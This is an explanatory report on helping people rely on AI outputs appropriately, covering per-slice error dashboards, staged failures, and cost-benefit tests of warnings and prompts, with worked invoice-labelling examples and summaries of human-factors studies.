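The display should stay up after the first few days, because clerks' own experience with the model will compete with it. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites work by Yin and colleagues in which people's trust in a model was affected by both its stated accuracy and the accuracy they saw for themselves. About one clerk in 13 will see the model get her first five foreign invoices right and may conclude that the warning is out of date.

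To test the display, an evaluator could randomly assign clerks to see no figure, the overall figure or the figures for each slice. The slice figures work if clerks check more foreign labels without also checking more domestic ones. The evaluator should also record how many errors clerks find, as in an experiment listed by *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) that gave people descriptions of an AI's failure patterns in three kinds of task. The evaluator should ask a separate group what accuracy they expect, because when Bhattacharya and colleagues asked participants this before the final choices, the question changed how often people switched to the weakest advisor.

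### What a dashboard can cost

Labelling 50 invoices of each kind at two minutes apiece takes 200 minutes, and using the slice figures saves the same amount of time over 1,000 invoices. A clerk who handles 20 invoices a day would need 50 working days to recover the time, while a team of ten such clerks would need five. Labels cost much more when they require a doctor or a lawyer, but cheap labels can distort the measured error rate. If labellers misjudge 5% of outputs, a model that is wrong 2% of the time will appear to be wrong about 7% of the time.

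The evaluator has to test the model again after each update. She can save some work by retesting the weakest slices first and giving the old results less weight. For example, she might count the 50 old foreign invoices as ten, and their 20 errors as four. If she then labels 20 outputs from the new version and finds two errors, the combined estimate is six errors in 30, or 20%. That is exactly the clerk's cutoff, so the display should keep prompting the clerk to check until more results are in. The evaluator must judge how much to discount the old results. The display should also show when the current version is untested.

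A developer that chooses which figures to publish can mislead people without stating anything false. It could test only domestic invoices, for example, and advertise 99% accuracy to a company whose invoices are mostly foreign. Erlei and colleagues point to food labelling, where makers of healthier products tend to disclose nutritional information voluntarily and others often don't. Mandatory disclosure can also be gamed, and they note that public report cards in healthcare led some providers to select their patients. As a safeguard, the customer or an outside tester could set the list of slices before testing and draw the samples. The dashboard should then show every slice on the list, including those marked "not tested".

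Even an accurate overall figure can lead people to accept more wrong answers. Suppose the clerk expected the model to be right 75% of the time and was checking every label. When she learns that it is right 95% of the time, she stops checking. This is a sensible response to the figure because it saves her 1,500 minutes per 1,000 invoices, but 50 wrong labels now get through instead of none, and 40 of them are on foreign invoices.

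Changes in presentation often have this kind of blanket effect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared several ways of showing advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. From one end of its range of displays to the other, acceptance of wrong advice rose by about nine points for every ten-point rise in acceptance of right advice. An evaluator who measured only overall agreement or average accuracy could count such a change as a success. She should report how often people accept wrong answers on each slice, before and after the dashboard appears. She should also leave the overall figure off the screen where the clerk decides whether to check a foreign invoice.

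## Show users staged failures

The clerk may see on a dashboard that 20 of 50 foreign invoices had wrong labels and still feel sure that she would have noticed. An evaluator can test that confidence with a staged failure, by showing her a label known to be wrong and then telling her about the mistake if she accepts it. Evaluators can do this in a training session before people use a model, or they can plant errors among real outputs during ordinary work. Small experiments support the training sessions. Airports and large employers have planted test cases in live work for years, and the best measurement of the results is discouraging.

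### More errors lowered bids, by less than the error rates suggest

The closest test of staged failures with a generative tool is an experiment by Anthis and colleagues in which people watched a tool attempt ten diagrams. Participants earned ten cents each time they correctly guessed whether the tool would succeed. After seeing a summary of all ten results, they bid to use the tool for a chance at 50 cents.

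The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five, a fall of 6 cents. Someone who took those error rates at face value and cared only about average winnings would have bid 45 cents after one error and 25 cents after five, a fall of 20 cents. But with a prior strength of 10, a person's prior belief counts as much as ten results. Seeing ten results should then move the belief only halfway, so the bid should fall by 10 cents between one error and five.

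| Errors in ten | Bid at face value | Bid with a prior strength of 10 | The same, with a 60% chance of writing a good enough prompt | Actual average bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 45 | 27 | 27 |
| 3 | 35 | 40 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 25 | 35 | 21 | 21 |

*Bids in cents. The third and fourth columns assume that people expected the tool to succeed 90% of the time.*

The fourth column shows why we should not conclude that people underreacted. Participants had to write their own prompts for the paid tasks. If they thought they had a 60% chance of writing one good enough for the tool to perform as it had in the demonstration, every bid should shrink by the same proportion. The warranted fall would then be six cents, which is what the researchers observed.

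The match doesn't prove that people reasoned this way, since the 60% is an assumption chosen to fit. A prior strength of about 23 would also produce a six-cent fall without any doubts about prompting, but only if people initially expected the tool to succeed just 39% of the time. An evaluator could settle much of this by giving a random half of the participants a ready-made prompt and asking everyone how likely the tool is to succeed with it.

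The researchers had expected errors on simple diagrams to discourage people from using the tool more than errors on complex ones, because a tool that can't handle a diagram of three boxes in a row seems unpredictable. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy diagrams and 25 cents after errors on hard ones, a difference that chance could explain. But people's ratings of how useful they expect AI to be fell slightly more after the easy errors.

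People could have taken into account which diagrams had failed and still made equal bids on average. A participant who learned that the tool fails on simple diagrams should bid less for those than for complex ones, and one who learned the opposite should do the reverse. The paid tasks included two easier diagrams, two harder ones and four in between, so their averages could easily be the same.

People who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI did react strongly to easy errors. After seeing five of them, they bid nine cents less than other people who had also seen five. This came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs repeating, but it would make sense if these people had weaker expectations to begin with.

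### Operators looked harder only where they had seen a failure

Experiments on control-room simulators have tested staged failures as training. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) used a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and proposed a repair. The researchers warned all 24 engineering students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training, and the experimenter made sure they knew.

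The students then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled the first nine faults correctly and missed the tenth.

| | Warned only | Warned and shown two missed faults |
|---|---|---|
| Checks per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14 | 19 |
| Failed to notice the first missed fault | 80% | 18% |
| Failed to notice the second missed fault | 22% | 18% |
| Share of the relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |

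*From Bahner and colleagues.*

The difference on the first missed fault is large, though the percentages probably represent only 8 people out of 10 and 2 out of 11. By the second missed fault, the groups were almost equal, because the students who had only heard the warning had now met a real failure. The staged failures therefore taught the students who saw them only what work would have taught them soon afterwards, but they learned it before a failure that counted. That matters a great deal in a job where the first missed fault can kill somebody, and much less in labelling invoices.

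The training did not help students with a different kind of failure. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, 74% of the students followed it, with no difference between the groups. The same laboratory had earlier staged wrong diagnoses instead of missed faults. According to Bahner and colleagues, that made people check diagnoses more thoroughly but did not make them watch the system more closely when the aid was silent. People seem to have judged the alarm and the diagnosis separately, each on its own record. This helps keep distrust from spreading to functions that work well, but it means that trainers have to stage every kind of failure that matters.

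The extra monitoring showed no sign of fading over the first nine faults, but those covered only about an hour of work. Another simulator experiment tested 45 people a week after training. Those who had seen only missed faults in training were very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis, and the differences in trust between the training groups disappeared during the three-hour test.

People can also check more without finding more errors. In the first experiment in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 18 people followed a wrong diagnosis. Eleven of them had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, so an evaluator who counted clicks would have recorded them as careful. But they had spent no longer on those readings than usual, whereas people who caught the error slowed down when the numbers didn't fit. The paper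 calls this "looking-but-not-seeing".

These results help explain why the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid even when other evidence contradicts it. In the experiments, staged failures reduced particular errors but did not completely prevent any of them.

### Lessons about language models helped on some subjects and hurt on others

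Most studies that teach people about a language model's weaknesses describe them instead of letting people encounter the errors. *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori et al., 2025) asked 20 people whether they would use GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, on each of 20 multiple-choice questions, both before and after teaching them the model's strengths and weaknesses. Eighteen of the 20 people got better at predicting where the model would fail.

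| Subject of the question | Right before teaching | Right after teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

*Accuracy at predicting the model's failures on selected subjects, from Stringham and colleagues.*

The losses seem to have come from participants applying a description to questions it didn't fit, which made them confidently wrong about whole subjects. Participants answered the same questions before and after the teaching, and there was no untaught group, so some of the overall improvement could come from thinking about the questions twice. The participants were also doctoral students in language technology and their friends, although those without graduate training in computer science gained more.

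An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues taught people the same descriptions and found that their answers with the model's help became no more accurate. Stringham and colleagues argue that accuracy was the wrong measure, since a person can recognize that a model is likely to be wrong and still not know the answer. That is a fair defence of the teaching, but recognizing a likely error helps such a user only if she can get the answer somewhere else.

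Some evidence suggests that a short course can change behaviour as well as predictions. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school students used a language model in a science task, at least in the short term. None of this work compares staged failures with a plain description of the same failures, which is the comparison trainers most need.

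### Airports plant fictional bombs

Airport screeners rarely see a real bomb, and people are bad at finding things they rarely see. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes experiments in which people found a smaller share of targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. At 2%, they also raised fewer false alarms and decided faster that nothing was there.

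Many airports therefore project stored images of bombs, guns and knives into the X-rays of real passengers' bags. Regulators in many countries require this, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). The screener learns immediately whether she has caught or missed a planted threat, and her employer can use the results to find screeners who miss too many.

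The method depends on realistic images. Some screeners say they spot planted threats by their artificial look, such as a bomb lying at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. A screener who learns to look for odd angles will do well on the tests and may miss a real bomb. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025), in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, had 83 professional screeners search 600 such images, with and without the threats. About one image in six looked artificial, and poor alignment did make threats easier to find. But they estimate that fixing the alignment would raise the airport's miss rate only from 11.7% to 12.8%, so the flaw mattered little there. The experiment measured how well screeners find planted threats, so it can't show how many more real ones they catch because of the planting.

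This problem could be worse with errors planted in a model's output. If an evaluator writes the errors by hand, or asks a different model to write them, users may learn to recognize the style of the planted errors and miss the model's own mistakes.

### Simulated phishing barely changed who clicked

Employers plant a different kind of test by sending staff fake phishing emails, which try to trick the reader into clicking a harmful link. Anyone who clicks sees a page explaining the trick. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) analysed eight months of these tests on 19,789 employees of a large Californian healthcare organization. The organization had randomly assigned people to one of four kinds of training page or to a control group that saw only an error message after clicking.

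Training lowered the share of recipients who clicked by 1.7 percentage points, but the wording of the email mattered far more. A message about their Outlook password got 1.8% of recipients to click, while one about vacation policy got 30.8%. An employer that sent the vacation message in January and the password message in June would see failures fall by 29 points even if employees had learned nothing. An evaluator who planted hard errors first and easy ones later would also see failures fall, so a test of planted errors needs a control group that gets the same errors at the same time but no explanation.

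The training had little chance to work. Over half of the sessions ended within ten seconds, and people completed only 24% of them. It also reached only those who clicked, typically about 10% of staff each month, although 56% clicked at least once over the eight months. People who completed an interactive lesson later had 19% lower odds of clicking than people who opened one without finishing it. People who finish lessons may be more careful anyway, but those who finished static text lessons showed no such advantage.

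Ho and colleagues also describe two trials by Lain and colleagues. The first, with 14,000 employees, found no benefit from training and some sign of harm. The second found a small benefit, but an email that only warned of consequences for future failures worked as well as the lesson. If that holds for AI models, much of a planted error's effect may come from reminding people that errors happen.

Planted errors could work better than simulated phishing emails because they appear in work the user is already paying attention to, and the explanation concerns a tool she will use again within a minute. But the phishing trials were far larger than the simulator experiments and took place in real jobs, so it is safest to expect planted errors to have a small effect.

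### How to stage a failure

These experiments suggest the following procedure, illustrated with the clerk's foreign invoices.

1. Choose errors that the current model really made. Stringham and colleagues offer two figures for deciding which kind to teach. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in a group of tasks, and the error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of right ones. In the clerk's case, 40 of the model's 50 errors per 1,000 invoices are on foreign invoices, so the coverage is 80%. The error ratio is 40/60, or 0.67, above the 0.5 that they use as a cutoff. For domestic invoices the ratio is about 0.01, and a lesson on them would waste her time.
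2. Have the user commit herself first. For each label, she chooses whether to accept it or check it, and says how likely it is to be right. Otherwise she can tell herself afterwards that she would have caught the error. Use inputs and prompts prepared by a skilled user, so that she can't blame her own.
3. Reveal the result at once, whether she was right or wrong. Show what in the invoice gave the error away, and have her mark it before she moves on. A page that she can close in two seconds will teach her very little.
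4. Explain the scope, using the facts that belong in an incident report. Then give her a few mixed cases and ask which ones the lesson applies to, because this is the step at which people went wrong on machine learning and moral scenarios.
5. Repeat the exercise when the model changes. On one set of school mathematics problems, Stringham and colleagues found five groups of skills that met their cutoff for GPT-3.5 and only one for its successor GPT-4o. Old lessons would have warned users away from work that the new model could do. A refresher may be necessary even without an update, since some of the security studies that Ho and colleagues review found that the benefit of a lesson had gone after one month, and others after four or five.

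If the evaluator hand-picks errors in the first step, the user can't learn from them how often the model fails. To show the user that rate, the evaluator has to draw the session's examples at random from real foreign invoices, including ones the model got right.

The session also has to be long enough. Suppose the clerk believes the model labels 95% of foreign invoices correctly, and holds that belief as firmly as if she had seen 20 examples. Ten random examples with four errors should lower her estimate to 83%, but checking only becomes worthwhile for her below 80%. Twenty examples with eight errors should lower it to about 78%, and she should start to check. Telling her the model's measured accuracy as well gives her more evidence than the session alone can.

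Random examples are unlikely to include a disaster that happens once in 10,000 tasks, such as an agent deleting a user's files. The evaluator can instead stage a deletion on a copy of the files, tell the user how rare it is, and have them practise restoring the files from a backup.

### Count planted errors separately

Suppose a model is wrong 1% of the time, and an employer replaces another 3% of its outputs with planted errors. Users who can't tell the planted errors from the model's own will see the model fail 4% of the time.

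Planted errors can make users overestimate the model's error rate and check outputs they should accept. Suppose an error costs $200 and a check costs $5, so checking is worthwhile only when the chance of an error is above 2.5%. If the real error rate is 1%, the expected loss from an unchecked output is $2, and users should accept it. If planted errors raise the apparent rate to 4%, the expected loss looks like $8, and users will spend $5 on every output to avoid an expected loss of $2. The employer should therefore label each planted error as soon as the user has responded to it, count planted and real errors separately, and leave planted errors out of any dashboard or incident report.

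Separate counts of planted and natural errors can also be used together to estimate how many natural errors there were, including those users missed. Say users catch 18 of the 30 planted errors, or 60%, and report six natural ones. If natural errors are equally hard to spot, those six are 60% of the total, so there were about ten. But if the planted errors are easier to spot, and users catch only 40% of the natural ones, there were 15. The artificial look of some airport images would also make this estimate too low.

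Airports plant fictional threats to keep screeners searching when real ones are rare, and honest labels may weaken that effect. A screener knows that almost every bomb she finds will be fictional, but she can't tell beforehand which ones, so she has to search anyway. The extra searching is worthwhile when a miss could bring down an aircraft, but for an output that carries a $2 risk, it is the waste calculated above. Planting errors in live work therefore suits tasks where users ought to check every output and have stopped doing so. A training session is better where they ought to check only some outputs.

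### What staged failures cost

The most predictable drawback of staged failures is the time they take. Bahner and colleagues needed two four-hour sessions, one of them to teach people to find faults by hand. Stringham and colleagues' lessons took up to 75 minutes, including both tests. The clerk's 20 examples would take about 40 minutes at two minutes each, and somebody has to collect and verify them first.

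Planting errors in live work also deceives people, if only for a few seconds. In the phishing trial, employees knew that tests would come but not when, and the organization assured them that the results would not affect their employment. The only debriefing was a page shown to those who clicked. An employer planting errors in a model's output can do better by getting agreement in advance and revealing every planted error, including those the user caught. Secrecy would also create a practical problem, because once people suspect that their employer plants errors, they can dismiss a real failure as another test.

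Thirty staged failures are too few to rank users reliably, though employers will be tempted to try. A user who catches 18 of 30 planted errors has a measured detection rate of 60%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 42% to 75%, so she can't be distinguished from most of her colleagues. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* advises airports to pool enough data before judging a screener, and to use a large library of representative threats.

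Users will miss some planted errors. Missing a planted image of a bomb harms nobody because there is no bomb in the bag, but a wrong label ends up in the accounts if the user misses it. If users caught 60% of 30 planted errors, 12 would get through. The software therefore has to hold back each planted output until the user has responded, then replace it with the original, which the employer should have saved. Where an output takes effect immediately, as when an agent sends an email or deletes a file, staged failures are safe only in a separate test environment.

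The largest drawback may be that users reject more correct work. When the targets people are looking for become more common, they find more of them but also raise more false alarms. Suppose staged failures lead users to catch three more of the ten natural errors in 1,000 outputs, but also to reject another 2% of the 990 correct ones. They would then reject about 20 more correct answers to catch three more errors. That may be worthwhile for prescriptions but not for invoice labels, and an evaluator who records only the errors caught can't tell whether it is.

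## Check that the remedy pays for itself

A user who rejects everything a model produces will never accept one of its errors, but she gets no benefit from the model either, so a fall in reliance is not in itself a success. Anthis and colleagues observed lower bids after more errors, but this doesn't show whether people could tell which diagrams the tool would get wrong. An evaluator has to count the right answers that users reject as well as the wrong ones they accept, and compare how much harm each kind of mistake does.

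### Sort disagreements into four outcomes

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues that defines four outcomes for cases where a user answers a question, sees a different answer from the model and then makes a final choice.

| | She switches to the model's answer | She keeps her own |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right and she was wrong | Correct reliance on the model | Under-reliance |
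| The model is wrong and she was right | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |

Relative AI reliance is the share of first-row cases in which she switches. Relative self-reliance is the share of second-row cases in which she keeps her answer. Someone who switches in 90 of 120 first-row cases scores 0.75 on relative AI reliance, and if she keeps her answer in 32 of 80 second-row cases, she scores 0.40 on relative self-reliance. A perfect judge would score 1 on both. The scheme leaves out cases where she and the model agreed from the start.

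A remedy that only makes people more stubborn raises the second score and lowers the first. The reverse also happens. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples were more willing to adopt right advice than people who saw explanations listing the factors behind a prediction. But they were also worse at keeping their own right answers than people who saw no explanation.

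### Put a price on each mistake

An evaluator can't tell from the two scores alone whether a trade-off was worthwhile, because they don't reflect how often each kind of case occurs or how serious its consequences are. To judge that, the evaluator needs all the model's answers, including those on which the user had no opinion of her own.

Suppose a model is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. Users accept 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. After a remedy, those rates fall to 85% and 60%. Each right answer that users reject wastes $10 of work.

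| | Before the remedy | After the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected | 45 | 135 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 80 | 60 |
| Total loss if an accepted error costs $100 | $8,450 | $7,350 |
| Total loss if an accepted error costs $30 | $2,850 | $3,150 |

The remedy saves $1,100 in the first case and loses $300 in the second. It prevents 20 accepted errors at the price of 90 more rejected right answers, which cost $900, so it breaks even when an accepted error costs $45. In general,

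break-even cost = c × p/(1 - p) × (fall in acceptance of right answers) / (fall in acceptance of wrong answers)

where c is the cost of rejecting a right answer and p is the model's accuracy. Here that is $10 × 9 × 10/20.

It also helps to compare users with a blanket policy. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses as its baseline either always following the AI or always following the person, whichever does better. In the $30 case, accepting every answer would cost $3,000. Users' decisions cost $150 less than that before the remedy and $150 more after it, so users would now do better to accept every answer.

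Guo and colleagues divide the remaining loss into two parts. One comes from following the AI too often or too rarely overall, and the other from following it in the wrong cases. Telling people the AI's overall accuracy might fix the first. The second calls for better information about individual cases, or more reason to use the information people already have.

The remedy in the example made users stricter but hardly changed how well they told right answers from wrong ones. In a standard model from signal detection theory, users reject any answer that looks suspicious enough, and the suspiciousness of right and wrong answers follows two overlapping bell curves. The distance between the centres of the curves measures how well users tell the two kinds of answer apart. The acceptance rates imply a distance of 0.80 standard deviations before the remedy and 0.78 after it. Strictness alone can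 still be worth paying for, as it is at $100.

Three adjustments make the break-even less favourable or less certain:

- The remedy takes time. If it adds 20 seconds to each case and an hour of work costs $30, it costs $167 per 1,000 cases, and the break-even rises from $45 to about $53.
- Users may replace a right answer with a wrong one. If that happens in more than 20 of the 90 additional rejections, the remedy creates more errors than it prevents, however much an error costs.
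- The measured changes are estimates. With 200 wrong answers in each group, a fall of 20 points could plausibly be anything from 11 to 29, which puts the break-even between $31 and $80 even if every other figure is exact. At a 10% error rate, each group would need 2,000 outputs to include that many wrong ones.

### Warnings and friction often make people stricter, not more accurate

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) tested three general remedies on 400 people. Each person answered two logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated the contents of two jars, first alone and then with advice from GPT-4o. Half of the advice on the logic questions was deliberately wrong. One group saw a reminder to verify the information, another saw the words the model was least certain of highlighted, and a third saw the reasoning without the final answer.

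| Logic questions | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Break-even if half of the advice is right | Break-even if 90% is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | 66% | 56% | | |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | Pays at any cost | Pays at any cost |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.8 | 7 |
| Final answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 0.4 | 4 |

*Shares are of cases where the person and the model first disagreed, from Bo and colleagues. The break-evens, calculated from those shares, give the cost of an accepted error as a multiple of the cost of rejecting a right answer.*

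The last two columns show why a remedy can look good in an experiment but do more harm than good at work. In the laboratory, highlighting is worthwhile even if accepting an error does slightly less harm than rejecting a right answer. With a model that is right in 90% of disagreements, highlighting is worthwhile only if accepting an error does at least seven times as much harm as rejecting a right answer. The true multiples are probably higher, because many of the people who followed wrong advice had started with a different wrong answer and lost nothing by switching.

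Only the reminder appeared to work, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks. The researchers judged each remedy by dividing the rate of following right advice by the rate of following wrong advice. The reminder raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04), but that was the only significant improvement in 12 such comparisons, and it was based on two questions. The improvement didn't recur on the jars, and no remedy clearly changed how many questions people got right.

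The ratio is also a poor measure of how well people spot errors, because it can rise when they merely become stricter about relying on advice. On the jar task, the same answers from the group with plain advice gave a ratio of 1.07 when the researchers counted any movement towards the advice as reliance, and 1.45 when they counted only near-complete adoption. In the 1,000-case example, the ratio rises from 1.19 to 1.42 although users are no better at spotting errors.

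A similar reminder, displayed prominently, didn't change how often medical students took advice attributed to ChatGPT. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* describes a randomized trial in which 186 fourth-year students diagnosed three cases and then received advice that disagreed with their diagnoses. The researchers made the cases ambiguous on purpose, so the trial tested whether a warning makes people more cautious, not whether it helps them reject wrong advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, which reviews this trial among others, finds that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. Descriptions of where a model tends to fail look more promising, but few studies have tested them.

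### Timing the remedy to the user's trust

A remedy may do less harm if it appears only when a user is likely to make a mistake. *Adjust for Trust* tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing written cases. After each of 30 problems, participants learned the right answer and rated their trust in a simulated AI from 0 to 10. Doctors accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

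When trust was below 5, the AI added an explanation supporting its answer. When trust was above 8, it added reasons why the answer might be wrong. The researchers added the share of wrong advice people accepted to the share of right advice they rejected. Supporting explanations cut this total by 9% to 38% when trust was low, and counter-explanations cut it by 19% to 36% when trust was high. Showing the same explanations every time worked less well and in some settings did harm.

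One weakness of the total is that it gives both rates equal weight, whatever the model's accuracy. In the 1,000-case example, it falls from 85 points to 75 even when an accepted error costs $30 and the remedy loses money. But people's final answers also became 8% to 20% more accurate at those moments, which is stronger evidence of a benefit. The groups had only 20 or 30 people each, though, and people who saw a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so the wait may explain some of the improvement.

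On the science questions, a forced ten-second pause after the advice reduced over-reliance when trust was high. A ten-second message before the advice, saying that the AI was thinking, did not reduce under-reliance when trust was low.

The practical obstacle is knowing when to intervene. The experiment asked for a trust rating after every answer, which few people would put up with at work, and the researchers couldn't infer trust accurately enough from behaviour alone.

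### Prompts that make people think first

AI agents often show a plan before they carry out a task, and a user who approves a bad plan may get a polished result that isn't what they needed. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review plans and drafts for five writing tasks, after planting an error in three of the plans. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step of the plan. A second had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it failed. A third did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed".

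People given the assumptions prompt accepted flawed work least often, and those given the what-if prompt accepted it most often. Chance is unlikely to explain that gap (p = 0.008), but neither group differed clearly from people who had no prompt. This result is much weaker than the claim in the paper's summary that the assumptions prompt "most effectively reduced overreliance".

The paper's adjusted analysis gives the assumptions group less than half the no-prompt group's odds of an accurate judgment. It also ranks the four groups in exactly the opposite order to the raw results and reverses which tasks were harder. The most likely explanation is that the statistical model was predicting mistakes instead of accurate judgments. If so, the assumptions prompt did beat having no prompt, but the researchers would need to confirm this before anyone relied on the result.

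Participants misjudged which prompt helped them. They rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either alone, although the combination did no better than the assumptions prompt and took more mental effort.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three prompts of this kind didn't reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into psychiatric judgments of the risk of violence. Raees and Papangelis classed the effect of interventions on appropriate reliance as positive in seven of the experiments they reviewed, negative in five and not explicit in six. An evaluator should therefore expect a general remedy to do little until a trial on their own users and tasks shows otherwise.

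### Choose a remedy that fits the cause

Incident reports, dashboards and staged failures can be more specific than a warning, but each addresses a different gap in what the user knows.

| | Incident report | Error dashboard | Staged failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause it addresses | She thinks the failure was a one-off or that the developer has fixed it | She doesn't know which outputs need checking | She thinks she would notice an error, or has never met this kind |
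| Data it needs | The facts of the case, the number of similar tasks and a test of the fix | A labelled random sample for each kind of task | Verified errors from the current model, mixed with right answers |
| Who pays | The developer, in investigation and bad publicity | Whoever labels the samples, again after each update | The employer, in staff time and preparation |
| How it fails | Without a rate, readers dismiss the case or avoid the model altogether | An overall figure changes how much people check but not what they check | Users learn to spot the staged errors, or reject more right answers |

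None of the three helps a user who has no alternative or no time to check.

A small labelled sample is usually the cheapest place to begin, because all three remedies can use it. It supplies the error rate for an incident report, the figures for a dashboard and the examples for a training session. If the errors turn out to be spread evenly across task types, a dashboard would show little beyond the overall error rate, and the money may be better spent on making checks faster.

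### Decide beforehand when to stop or repeat it

An evaluator who chooses a standard after seeing the results will be tempted to keep any remedy that changed something. Before she starts, she should write down the two costs, the break-even point and the date of the next test. She should also keep a randomly chosen group without the remedy for comparison.

The first retest should use new items and come after the novelty has worn off, perhaps a month later. Bo and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore warnings that are usually unfounded, and suggest showing a disclaimer only where error rates are high. The remedy's benefit may also fade faster than its harm. Suppose that after a month users in the example accept 75% of wrong answers, nearly as many as at the start, but still accept only 85% of right ones. Even at $100 an error, the remedy now loses $400 per 1,000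 cases. She should withdraw it, or repeat it if a new session restores the original gain and costs less than that gain is worth.

A model update calls for another test, even if the new version is better. If accuracy rises from 90% to 95% and users respond to the remedy exactly as before, there are more right answers to reject and fewer errors to catch, so the break-even cost of an error rises from $45 to $95. If an error costs $60, the remedy was worth having before the update but should be dropped after it. Without another test, a remedy that was justified for one version can stay in place for later versions where it is no longer worth having.

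The last check is whether the remedy changes how people use other tools. The review of organization-backed advisors describes an intervention that made people more sceptical of AI in general without reducing the influence of the particular misinformation they saw. The evaluator can estimate the cost of such scepticism by comparing how many of an unrelated tool's right and wrong answers each group accepts. If the remedy leads users to reject another 2% of 2,000 right answers from that tool, at $10 each, it wastes $400 and its $1,100 saving falls to $700. If users also catch more of that tool's errors, the money this saves is added to the total.
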